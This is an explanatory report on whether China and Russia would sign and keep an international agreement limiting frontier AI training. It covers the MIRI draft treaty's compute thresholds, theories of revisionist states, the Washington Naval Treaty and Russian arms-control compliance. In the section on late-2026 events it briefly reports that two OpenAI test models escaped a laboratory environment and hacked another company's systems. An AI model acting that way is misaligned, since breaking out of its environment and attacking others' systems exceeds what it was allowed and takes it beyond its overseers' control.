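# Would China and Russia comply with an international agreement on frontier AI training?

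## What an agreement on frontier AI training would ask of a state

An international agreement on frontier AI training would commit governments to limit how developers within their borders build the most capable AI systems. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted texts. A common objection to these drafts is that China and Russia would refuse to sign, or would sign and then cheat. The strength of that objection depends first on what the two governments would have to do, which varies widely between proposals.

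"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A developer produces one in a training run, a computation that adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its output. Developers first pre-train the model on very large datasets, then adapt it to particular tasks in post-training. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and an agreement can restrict training while leaving inference mostly unrestricted.

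Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A single Nvidia H100, the chip analysts commonly use for comparison, would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). Developers do it in days or weeks by linking thousands of chips in a data centre. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in 2025, took roughly 3×10²⁴ FLOP.

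Most proposals limit compute because it is the one ingredient of a frontier model that is hard to hide. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, whereas a data centre with hundreds of thousands of AI chips draws as much power as a small city. The chips also come through a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs the great majority of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. China's emerging domestic chip industry is the main exception. Compute is also easy to measure, but it is only a proxy. Governments care about what a model can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training it.

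### The MIRI draft

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI developers are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Its technical governance team published the full text with commentary in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to halt progress towards systems far smarter than humans, possibly for decades. It is a useful example because it is one of the more demanding proposals, and a government willing to comply with it would probably comply with a milder one.

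The draft's core rules depend on how much compute a training run uses. It bans any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP on existing models, because developers have released many of them openly and no government can recall them. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and wait for written approval. Developers do not have to report runs below 10²² FLOP.

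These limits are below the frontier of 2025 and even further below that of late 2026. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. The draft would therefore require more than a freeze. Leading developers in the United States and China would have to stop doing things they now do routinely, although they could keep selling access to their existing models.

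The agreement would define a "covered chip cluster" as any linked set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each government would have to find every such cluster on its territory, move it into a declared facility or place it under monitoring where it stands, and submit a register, which it would then update every 90 days. Transfers would need two weeks' notice and approval. New chips would be monitored from the factory onwards, and production would stop where monitoring is impossible. Checks on what the declared chips are doing would rely on inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use.

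The figure of 16 looks oddly low until one sees how long clusters of various sizes need to reach the thresholds. The draft's estimates assume H100-class chips running at half their peak speed:

| Chips in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP (reporting begins) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (ban begins) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours |

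A large data centre could exceed the agreement's training limit in an afternoon. Knowing where the data centre is does not help much in checking compliance unless someone also knows what it is computing.

The restrictions on research are the most intrusive part of the draft agreement. They cover better training methods for general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. A government would have to stop people within its jurisdiction from doing, funding, teaching or publishing research that the agreement's technical body classes as prohibited. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain legal.

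Scher and colleagues clearly dislike restricting research, but they defend it by pointing to how quickly algorithms improve. Better algorithms have historically cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and the draft requires no report below that level. A state could obey the training limit, let its researchers keep improving algorithms, and still end up with the systems the limit was meant to prevent.

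### Who governs it, and in what order

The United States and China are the only initial members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries must be physically present to approve any training run in the monitored band, wherever it takes place. The two countries have this central role because they lead in AI capability. By the draft's estimate, if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and if both countries halted without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

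The arrangement is fairly attractive to China because it gives up the American lead, as the draft admits, and makes Beijing a co-manager of the whole regime. It is much less attractive to Russia. A Russian laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need signatures from an American and a Chinese official on site, while Moscow would have no corresponding power over American or Chinese laboratories. The council can expand, and the drafters leave its eventual membership to negotiation. A parallel version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 with a seat for each permanent member of the UN Security Council, including Russia. That council decides most matters by simple majority, so Russia could vote on them but not veto them. The choice of council design would probably affect Russia's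 willingness to join more than the exact thresholds would.

Nobody expects governments to sign all this at once. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in six stages, which they describe as hypothetical:

1. The two governments issue a joint declaration on responsible development, renounce the first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin to track chips.
2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly disclosures on high-consequence systems and notify each other before major training runs.
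3. They negotiate the limits and test the methods for verifying chip use.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world uses the time to work on controlling superintelligence and on problems such as misuse and unemployment.
6. Development resumes under supervision.

Until the fourth stage a government gives up information and some freedom of action. It keeps its ability to train.

Weaker agreements would require less of a state, or something different. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety warnings, a standing working group on testing and restrictions, and a joint commitment to publish research on keeping AI systems under control. An alert channel would require a state only to answer calls and tell the truth. Shared testing is harder because a state would have to show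 a rival what its models can do. An agreement to slow down would restrict training itself, but without a fixed ceiling the parties would keep arguing over what counts as slow. Limits on deployment would let a government train any model as long as the public cannot use it. Washington imposed such limits on its own companies in 2026, when it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for several weeks. These limits would do very little to stop a state from building a powerful model for its own army or intelligence service.

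### Five choices inside "compliance"

People who ask whether China or Russia "would comply" may mean any of five decisions, and a good answer about one is poor evidence about the others.

A state that signs the agreement is promising to comply with it. Suppose Russia signs because the draft lets only members buy AI chips from other members. Its signature would then show that it wants chips, but not whether the register it submits 120 days later will be complete.

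A state complies if it behaves as the agreement requires, whatever its motive. For example, China would be complying if Beijing told a Chinese company to cancel a successor to DeepSeek-V3 whose planned training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company canceled it. Beijing might do this because it feared losing control of AI, feared sanctions or lacked chips. The motive matters when circumstances change, since a state that complied because it lacked chips may behave differently once it has them.

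A state cheats if it secretly violates the agreement while remaining a party to it. For example, its defence ministry could leave 1,000 H100s off the register, install them at a military site and complete a prohibited training run in about twelve days. Paying a few mathematicians to look for a more efficient training algorithm would also break the agreement, even without a large run. Scher and colleagues concede that such research might need only a handful of people and ordinary hardware.

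The draft agreement allows a party to withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula familiar from arms control. It also requires the departing state to surrender or disable its covered clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment during that year, a condition for which the drafters found no ready precedent. China might announce that it suspects a secret American project, give notice, refuse to part with its data centres and start a run of 10²⁶ FLOP when the year is up. Other states would see this coming, but the danger is breakout, which means moving from permitted to prohibited development fast enough to gain an advantage before others respond.

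A holdout is a state that never joins the agreement. Russia, for example, could stay outside, offer jobs and residence permits to engineers whose research had become illegal elsewhere, and run their experiments on smuggled chips. It would break no promise, but it could still undo the agreement for everyone else. The draft would deny non-members chips and equipment and, as a last resort, permit the use of force against their AI facilities. A member can also cheat by helping a holdout, as China would if it deliberately ignored a Chinese firm's sales of chips to Russia.

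### Why the question is live in late 2026

Few people outside research institutes discussed limits on training as practical policy until July 2026, when the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared. By September more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter argues that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country is in a position to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

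The letter calls for a way to slow AI development but doesn't specify when to use it. Its signatories agree on little else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one.

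The letter's timing helped it, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company's systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN). Anthropic has gone further and called for a lawful and verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing "as soon as possible". The Center for American Progress notes that both companies paused some training after incidents of this kind and largely resumed it once they had strengthened their safeguards.

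No government has agreed to limit a training run. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause". That month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and in November they reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. That understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and it concerns how armed forces use AI, whatever the size of the model. During the same trip Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

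## Status-quo and revisionist states

The US National Security Strategy of December 2017 listed "the revisionist powers of China and Russia" as the first of three sets of challengers to the country. According to The Strategist's *The US and China*, a commentary from an Australian defence think tank, the document used the word "revisionist" only that once. Still, the label implies a prediction about treaties. Status-quo states value the existing distribution of power and rules more than what they could gain by changing them, so they should sign treaties and keep them. Revisionist states value the change more, so they should refuse to sign, exploit a treaty while they belong to it, or leave once it gets in their way.

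If that prediction holds, a limit on AI training would mostly restrain the countries that least need it. But the argument works only if the label "revisionist" fits China and Russia and predicts whether a state will keep its promises. Both are harder to establish than official use of the label suggests.

### Where the distinction comes from

The word "revisionist" first described states that wanted to revise a treaty. After the First World War, Germany and Hungary wanted to undo the peace settlement that Britain and France wanted to preserve. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) lists the names given to this contrast by realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and interest. E. H. Carr, a British historian writing in 1939, spoke of satisfied and dissatisfied powers. He distrusted the satisfied ones because countries that had won the last war tended to present their own interest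 in order as everybody's interest. Hans Morgenthau, in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), contrasted status-quo powers with imperialistic ones. He was classifying policies, so a country could change category when its government's aims changed.

A. F. K. Organski used the distinction to explain when great powers fight. In his power transition theory, set out in 1958, one dominant state has shaped the international rules to suit itself and its friends. Other states industrialise at different speeds, and occasionally one catches up. War becomes likely when that state is nearly as strong as the dominant one and is also dissatisfied with the rules. Both conditions matter, because a satisfied state has no reason to fight and a weak one has little chance of winning. Earlier balance-of-power theorists had instead expected rough equality to keep the peace.

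Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power*, describe the wider family of theories that includes Organski's. The dominant state maintains its order by granting or withholding things other states want, such as access to markets and military protection. If the rising powers are satisfied, the order survives their rise. If they want more status or different rules, the dominant state must accommodate them or face growing challenges, which in these theories often end in a general war. *Preventive or Revisionist Challenge During Power Transition* summarises the usual argument about China, in which Beijing would be safest if it outranked the United States and rewrote the rules, while Washington is the satisfied power defending the existing ones.

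The theory depends heavily on how one decides which states are satisfied. Cooley and colleagues quote the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, who observed that power-transition theorists define status-quo states as those that helped design the rules and benefit from them. By that definition, the United States qualifies almost regardless of what it does, while a rising China is suspected of revisionism from the start.

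### Schweller's scale

Schweller was arguing against a different assumption. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of the previous generation, held that states care first about keeping their place in the international system. Stephen Walt then studied alliances and concluded that states usually join forces against whichever state threatens them most. Schweller replied that Walt had studied only threatened states, which naturally looked for safety, and that many states pick a side because they hope to gain from it. Italy, for example, declared war on France in 1940 more to get a share of the spoils than to protect itself from Germany.

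To bring such states back into the theory, Schweller defined a state's interest as *x* − *y*, where *x* is how much the state would sacrifice to gain more of what it values (territory, influence, prestige) and *y* is how much it would sacrifice to defend what it already has. A state is revisionist if the result is positive and status-quo if it is negative. He sorted states along this scale into four types named after animals. The scores out of ten in the table are only illustrations, since Schweller gives none.

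| Type | Would pay to defend (*y*) | Would pay to extend (*x*) | *x* − *y* | Typical conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 9 | 2 | −7 | Deters or fights aggressors, or leaves the job to others |
| Lamb | 2 | 1 | −1 | Appeases, keeps its distance or joins the stronger side |
| Jackal | 7 | 9 | +2 | Follows a likely winner for a share of the gains |
| Wolf | 2 | 10 | +8 | Takes great risks to expand |

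Schweller classes Hitler's Germany and Napoleon's France as wolves, Mussolini's Italy as a typical jackal, and France in the 1930s as a lamb.

The subtraction discards the size of the two numbers. The lamb and the jackal in the table are only three points apart, although the jackal would fight hard for a great deal and the lamb would barely fight for anything. Estimating what a state would risk to escape a treaty requires both numbers, and the label shows only which one is larger.

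Schweller wrote about alliances and did not apply the scale to arms control, but parts of it carry over. A wolf would sign only to gain time. A jackal, or limited revisionist, is opportunistic and dislikes risk, and Schweller notes that it follows lions on the verge of victory as readily as it follows wolves. It might therefore join an AI agreement that Washington and Beijing both backed, if joining gave it access to chips and staying out would cause it trouble. It would stay loyal for about as long as the coalition looked strong.

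His definitions also depend on the use of force. Revisionist states will use military means to get what they want, and expect the gains from expansion to outweigh the losses from war. Status-quo states may also want more influence, but they won't fight for it. They do want more military power when they feel threatened. Even a fully satisfied state would therefore want a powerful AI programme if it feared a rival's, and from outside, its data centres would look much like those of a revisionist state.

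### How scholars measure the label

Schweller conceded that the terms are "somewhat nebulous and difficult to operationalize". Johnston made the best-known attempt to pin them down, in an article about China. He put five questions to a state's record:

1. Does it join the institutions that regulate how states behave?
2. Once it has joined, does it follow their rules?
3. When it gets a chance to change the rules, does it change them in ways that defeat their purpose?
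4. Does it clearly prefer a radical redistribution of material power?
5. Does it act on that preference, with military force as a main tool?

The first three questions concern rules and the last two concern power. In *Is China a Status Quo Power*, Johnston (2003) replied to commentators who saw China as a growing source of instability. He carefully concluded that its behaviour in some cases pointed more towards a status-quo orientation. But China was much weaker then than it is now. It had joined the World Trade Organization only about a year earlier and had not yet built its artificial islands in the South China Sea.

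If, as Johnston's second question implies, following the rules is part of what makes a state status-quo, then "status-quo states comply" is partly true by definition. The claim helps forecast compliance only if good behaviour in one field is evidence of how a state will behave in another, for example if a country's record in trade disputes helps predict what it would do with undeclared AI chips.

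Johnston's later work gives reasons to doubt that. *China in a World of Orders* (Johnston 2019) argues that China faces several international orders rather than a single American-led liberal one. These orders cover domains such as military affairs, human rights, trade, the environment and information, and China supports some, opposes others and partly supports the rest. A treaty on AI training would add another. Its inspections and declared facilities would resemble military arms control, while its limits on what researchers may publish would be closer to the rules on information. China's average support across all domains would therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat either part of the treaty.

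Other scholars have looked for behaviour that is easier to observe. M. Taylor Fravel, who studies China's use of force, treats a country's handling of its territorial disputes as a key indicator, because states have gone to war over territory more often than over any other issue. Scott Kastner and Phillip Saunders counted foreign trips by China's top leaders between 1998 and 2008, on the theory that a revisionist challenger would visit different places from a satisfied power. According to PoliSciData's summary, the pattern overall fitted a status-quo China better than a revisionist one. But the travel data show whom leaders wanted to meet, which is weak evidence of whether they would keep a secret data centre.

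These studies look only at China, but "revisionist" is a comparative label. Chan, Hu and He (2019) therefore applied the same tests to China and the United States over time in *Discerning states' revisionist and status-quo orientations*. They compared policy statements, participation in international institutions and agreements, and United Nations votes. Their results challenge the assumption that rising powers tend to be revisionist and established powers always defend the existing order. The scholarly blog Duck of Minerva states the finding more bluntly, saying that the United States has "some very revisionist coloring" compared with China.

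This comparison is a useful corrective, but each of its three measures has a weakness. A state can issue policy statements without changing its behavior. General Assembly resolutions are mostly non-binding, and China often shares the positions of the developing countries that form the majority there, so it can vote with them without giving up much. Participation in agreements is the most relevant measure, but signing one shows only that a state has made a promise. The comparison still undercuts the inference that China would break a treaty simply because it is rising, or that the United States would keep one because it built the present system.

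Part of the disagreement comes from using "revisionist" to mean several things. *Problems with Revisionism*, from the Stanford research centre APARC, reports Oriana Skylar Mastro's argument, which separates the outcomes a state wants from the process by which it pursues them. She thinks that China wants revisionist outcomes in international institutions but does not intend to pursue them through a revisionist process. She also objects to the moral judgement the terms carry, since the United States was revisionist after 1945, when it set up the network of institutions that now counts as the status quo.

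Cooley and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. They criticise Schweller's single scale because it measures how badly a state wants change without recording what it wants to change. They separate the balance of military power from the rest of the international order, meaning its rules, institutions and distribution of other goods, and this gives four pure types:

| | Accepts the balance of military power | Wants to change it |
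|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the order** | Status-quo | Positionalist |
| **Wants to change the order** | Reformist | Revolutionary |

Real states fall between these corners, and their positions can change. On this scheme, the United States under George W. Bush and in Donald Trump's first term leaned towards reformism. It accepted a distribution of power that favoured it but objected to various rules and institutions. A one-dimensional scale can't place a state that defends its position and attacks the rules at the same time.

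Cooley and colleagues place Russia closer to the revolutionary corner and give two explanations for its position. Some observers think Moscow mainly wanted security, saw NATO expansion and the spread of liberal politics as threats, and concluded that the international order itself was an obstacle. Others think it mainly wanted status and tried to change the balance of power when it could not gain that status under American dominance. The difference could matter in a negotiation, since a promise of security would do little to satisfy a government that mainly wants status.

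They also report that many scholars regard Russia as much more aggressively revisionist than China, although China has far more power to pursue its ambitions. One explanation is that China has done well under existing arrangements and can expect to be stronger later, so it has reason to wait, while Russia faces decline and has more reason to gamble now. Pisciotta's *Regional and Global Revisionism* (2023) likewise uses perceived decline, alongside dissatisfaction, as a starting point for comparing the two countries.

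The evidence that Russia is revisionist is much stronger than the evidence that China is. An explainer on the term in The Conversation calls the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 clear efforts to overturn the post-Cold War order. Annexation by force was once an ordinary way for states to gain power, but the rules have forbidden it since 1945, so Cooley and colleagues count the 2014 annexation as a challenge to the order as well as a grab for territory. About a year before the full-scale invasion, Ashford (2021) wrote in an Atlantic Council brief that there was "remarkably limited evidence" for American strategy's assumption of fundamentally aggressive revisionist states. Her point that China's intentions remain an open question has held up better than that general claim.

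The two dimensions are helpful for thinking about AI because an agreement on training would both create new rules and change who is ahead. Suppose a limit stopped American and Chinese developers at the same level. A positionalist China, content with most rules but unhappy with American military superiority, might welcome the limit because it would end the American lead. A reformist China could accept the effect on power and still object to foreign inspectors. Both are revisionist, but they would negotiate over quite different clauses.

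### The claim that every great power is revisionist

John Mearsheimer thinks the distinction between status-quo and revisionist states is mostly irrelevant. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the main statement of offensive realism, he argues that great powers cannot safely be satisfied until they dominate their region. He starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states; great powers all have some capacity to hurt each other; no state can be certain of another's intentions; survival is every state's first goal; and states act rationally. If a government can't know what its neighbour will want in twenty years, and nobody will come to its rescue, the safest course is to be much stronger than the neighbour. States that only want to survive therefore end up seeking power at each other's expense.

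He allows one exception, a state that already dominates its region, which would like to keep things as they are. In modern times only the United States has reached that position. On this view China will try to dominate Asia as it grows, however peaceful its present leaders may be, and we can learn very little about whether it will do so from its record in international institutions.

The argument is strongest on intentions, because governments change and an AI agreement would have to outlast several of them. Its claim that uncertainty leads states to seek dominance is more open to challenge, and realists themselves disagree about it. Those who follow Waltz reply that a state grabbing for power frightens its neighbours into combining against it, so a cautious government often makes itself safer by not seeking more power. Germany tried to dominate Europe twice in the last century and ended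 up occupied and divided. Schweller objects instead that some states want more than safety, and that a theory in which all states behave alike for the same reason gives no way to tell them apart from the rest.

Rynning and Ringsmose similarly argue in *Why Are Revisionist States Revisionist* that modern realists in both camps poorly understand why the international system changes, because they tend to assume either that all states are status-quo players or that all are revisionists. This is a serious problem for forecasting treaty compliance. If China, Russia, India and every other great power outside North America share the same label, it can't explain why one of them keeps an agreement that another breaks. Mearsheimer also argues that great powers hold back when seizing an advantage would do them more harm than good, so even his theory leaves room for a revisionist state to obey a limit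 it dislikes.

### The test of the Washington Naval Treaty

The naval treaty that five powers signed in Washington in February 1922 is a good test of the prediction because it roughly resembled a limit on computing power. The leading states capped an expensive strategic technology that was fairly easy to count, in this case capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of them, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. The treaty also stopped most new construction of capital ships for ten years and limited any new one to 35,000 tons, but it had no inspectors.

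Japan was by then already something of a jackal. Schweller notes that it had joined the First World War on the Allied side because it wanted German possessions in Asia. Yet it signed a treaty that fixed its fleet at three-fifths of the American one, although a crude reading of the theory implies that it should have refused. Its naval planners wanted seven-tenths, which they considered the minimum for defending the western Pacific, but American codebreakers learned from Tokyo's telegrams that it would settle for less. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, judged that Japan could not afford a race against American shipyards and would fall further behind without a treaty than with one. In return for Japan's signature, Washington and London promised not to fortify most of their island bases in the western Pacific any further.

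Japan then kept to the treaty's central limit, on battleships, until the treaty expired. It cancelled battleships, sank the unfinished *Tosa* and turned two other hulls into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed.

Japan behaved less well on smaller warships. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each, and several Japanese cruisers exceeded that by about a thousand tons. Small aircraft carriers did not at first count towards the carrier limit, so Japan legally designed one to fall below the size threshold. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed that gap and limited the total tonnage of cruisers. Japan then declared its new *Mogami* class at 8,500 tons, well below the true figure, and designed the ships to take larger guns later, which it fitted after the limits had lapsed. Italy also built overweight cruisers. The violations gave both navies somewhat better ships but did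 not upset the balance in battleships that the first treaty existed to protect.

Meanwhile, Japan's wider conduct changed completely. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. The Loop's *China may be challenging the US-led international order* compares the Japan of 1926 to 1941 with China between 1989 and 2019. In that comparison, China has so far looked like an "incremental" revisionist, while Japan is classed as a textbook revolutionary one, with military spending that grew faster than America's or Britain's. Yet Japan went on observing the limit on battleships for several years after it seized Manchuria.

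Japan followed the treaty's own terms for withdrawal. On 29 December 1934 its government gave the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. When Japan gave notice, naval officers who resented the ratio had already pushed aside many of those who had accepted it, and designers were working on the battleship *Yamato*. The shipyard laid the ship's keel in November 1937. At about 64,000 tons, *Yamato* was nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed. Japan went to great lengths to hide the ship's size, even though no treaty restricted it by then.

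The prediction was wrong about Japan's signature, partly right about exploitation and right about departure, though Japan left only after more than a decade. It is also rather hard to refute, because "refuse, exploit or leave" covers almost everything except faithful membership. A government deciding whether to sign with a suspected revisionist needs to know which of the three to expect and when, and labelling Japan revisionist would have helped very little with that in 1922. Shipyard capacity, the cost of an arms race and the balance between two groups of naval officers would have been more informative.

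The naval case shows why a revisionist state might come to resent an agreement it once found useful, though one treaty can't establish a rule and battleships are much easier to see than training runs. Steven Ward, one of the three scholars behind the four-type scheme, argues that rising states often begin by seeking more status within the existing order and turn against it after repeated rebuffs. The naval ratio was probably such a rebuff, because it put Japan's inferior rank in writing. Japanese negotiators asked for equality at the next London conference and walked out in January 1936 when they did not get it. The MIRI draft gives vetoes to the United States and China, so Russia's position under it would be much closer to Japan's than China's would be.

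## How China and Russia have kept earlier treaties

A government deciding whether to trust China or Russia to keep an agreement would look first at whether they kept earlier ones. Much of the public evidence comes from the United States, a rival with its own reasons to accuse them. The US State Department reports to Congress on treaty compliance every year. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, complained in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that one edition offered little evidence for its charges.

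The U.S. State Department's compliance reports are still useful because they separate violations, which the department considers established, from "compliance concerns", where it has grounds for suspicion but the facts or the law remain uncertain. *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) finds Russia in violation of the ban on biological weapons but records only concerns about China under the same treaty. It also finds the United States in compliance with all its agreements, which is to be expected in a report by the U.S. government.

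### Russia and the Soviet Union

The worst violation on either country's record is the Soviet Union's breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) traces the violation to the end of 1971, when the party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the existing weapons programme. The Soviet Union was therefore already building up its programme when it signed the convention in April 1972.

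The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Britain's original draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators dropped both. The Soviet programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme included at least seven or eight plants that could together start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to.

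Outsiders suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme long before they could prove it. In 1979 an anthrax leak at a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. They got proof in October 1989, when the director of one of the programme's main laboratories defected to Britain. The American and British governments protested the following spring, and Soviet officials drafted a denial. According to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, the deputy foreign minister told the official who delivered the draft that he knew "none of what is written here is true".

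Mikhail Gorbachev also knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders, while signing larger arms agreements than any Soviet leader before him. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to end it. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but its negotiators stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg notes that the three main military sites were still closed to such visits in 2014. The U.S. State Department thinks Russia absorbed the programme and still runs it. Russia denies having such weapons or doing illegal work on them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

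American intelligence may have given Moscow an excuse to cheat. After President Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme in 1969, a double agent working for the FBI and the Army told the Soviets that it was continuing in secret. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concluded that this did not affect Moscow's decision, but a state that thinks its rival is cheating has more reason to cheat too.

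Moscow at first complied much better with the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles by 1991 while American inspectors watched. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia then began developing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, "probably by the mid-2000s", according to the American findings in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*.

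Russia disguised the missile's tests by using an exception in the treaty. A party could fly a missile to prohibited ranges from a fixed launcher if it did not intend to base that missile on land. Russia first flew the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres. It then flew the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. As CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)* explains, each kind of test could look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile that could reach prohibited ranges. Russia had completed the test programme by 2015, according to ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, a statement from the head of US intelligence.

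The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2014, several years after the first flights of the 9M729 missile. It did not name the missile until late 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and by the end of 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions of it. Russia denied the charge. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, and Russia announced a moratorium on deploying missiles of this range, which it extended to the 9M729 in 2020. In October 2020 Putin offered to let inspectors look for the 9M729 in Kaliningrad if Russians could inspect American missile defence launchers in Romania and Poland, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. The two sides never carried out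 these inspections.

Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025 and blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia lifts moratorium on deployment of intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025) reports. Ukraine says Russia has fired the 9M729 at it, including twice in 2022, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025). The cheating gave Russia a useful weapon, but it also freed the United States to build its own. The United States has since sent launchers that the treaty would have banned to the Philippines and Japan.

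Russia complied with the part of the Chemical Weapons Convention that inspectors could observe. It declared the world's largest stockpile, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in 2017 under international supervision. Six months later, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. In August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight in Siberia, and European laboratories found an agent from the same family in his samples. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the United States treats both attacks as Russian violations, but Moscow denies both.

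The inspectors could count shells at declared depots, but they had little chance of finding the counterfeit perfume bottle that held the poison used in the Salisbury attack. After the attack, Western governments expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions. In 2019 the treaty's members added Novichok agents to the list of controlled chemicals. In 2023 they voted Russia off the executive council of the body that enforces the ban, though Russia remains a party to the treaty.

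New START is the most encouraging Russian case. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other's bases at short notice. In one kind of inspection, the host declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the visitors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications in about a decade, according to FAS's *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*.

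Inspections under New START stopped in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though he promised to respect its numerical limits. He said he would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and began withholding its own data in response.

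Russia last declared its warheads in September 2022, when it reported 1,549, one below the New START limit. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. The department thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, but it could not tell without inspections. Satellites and other national intelligence could still rule out a large build-up.

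New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year and that Washington never formally answered. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, had called New START a failed agreement and argued that the West would do better to help defeat Russia in Ukraine.

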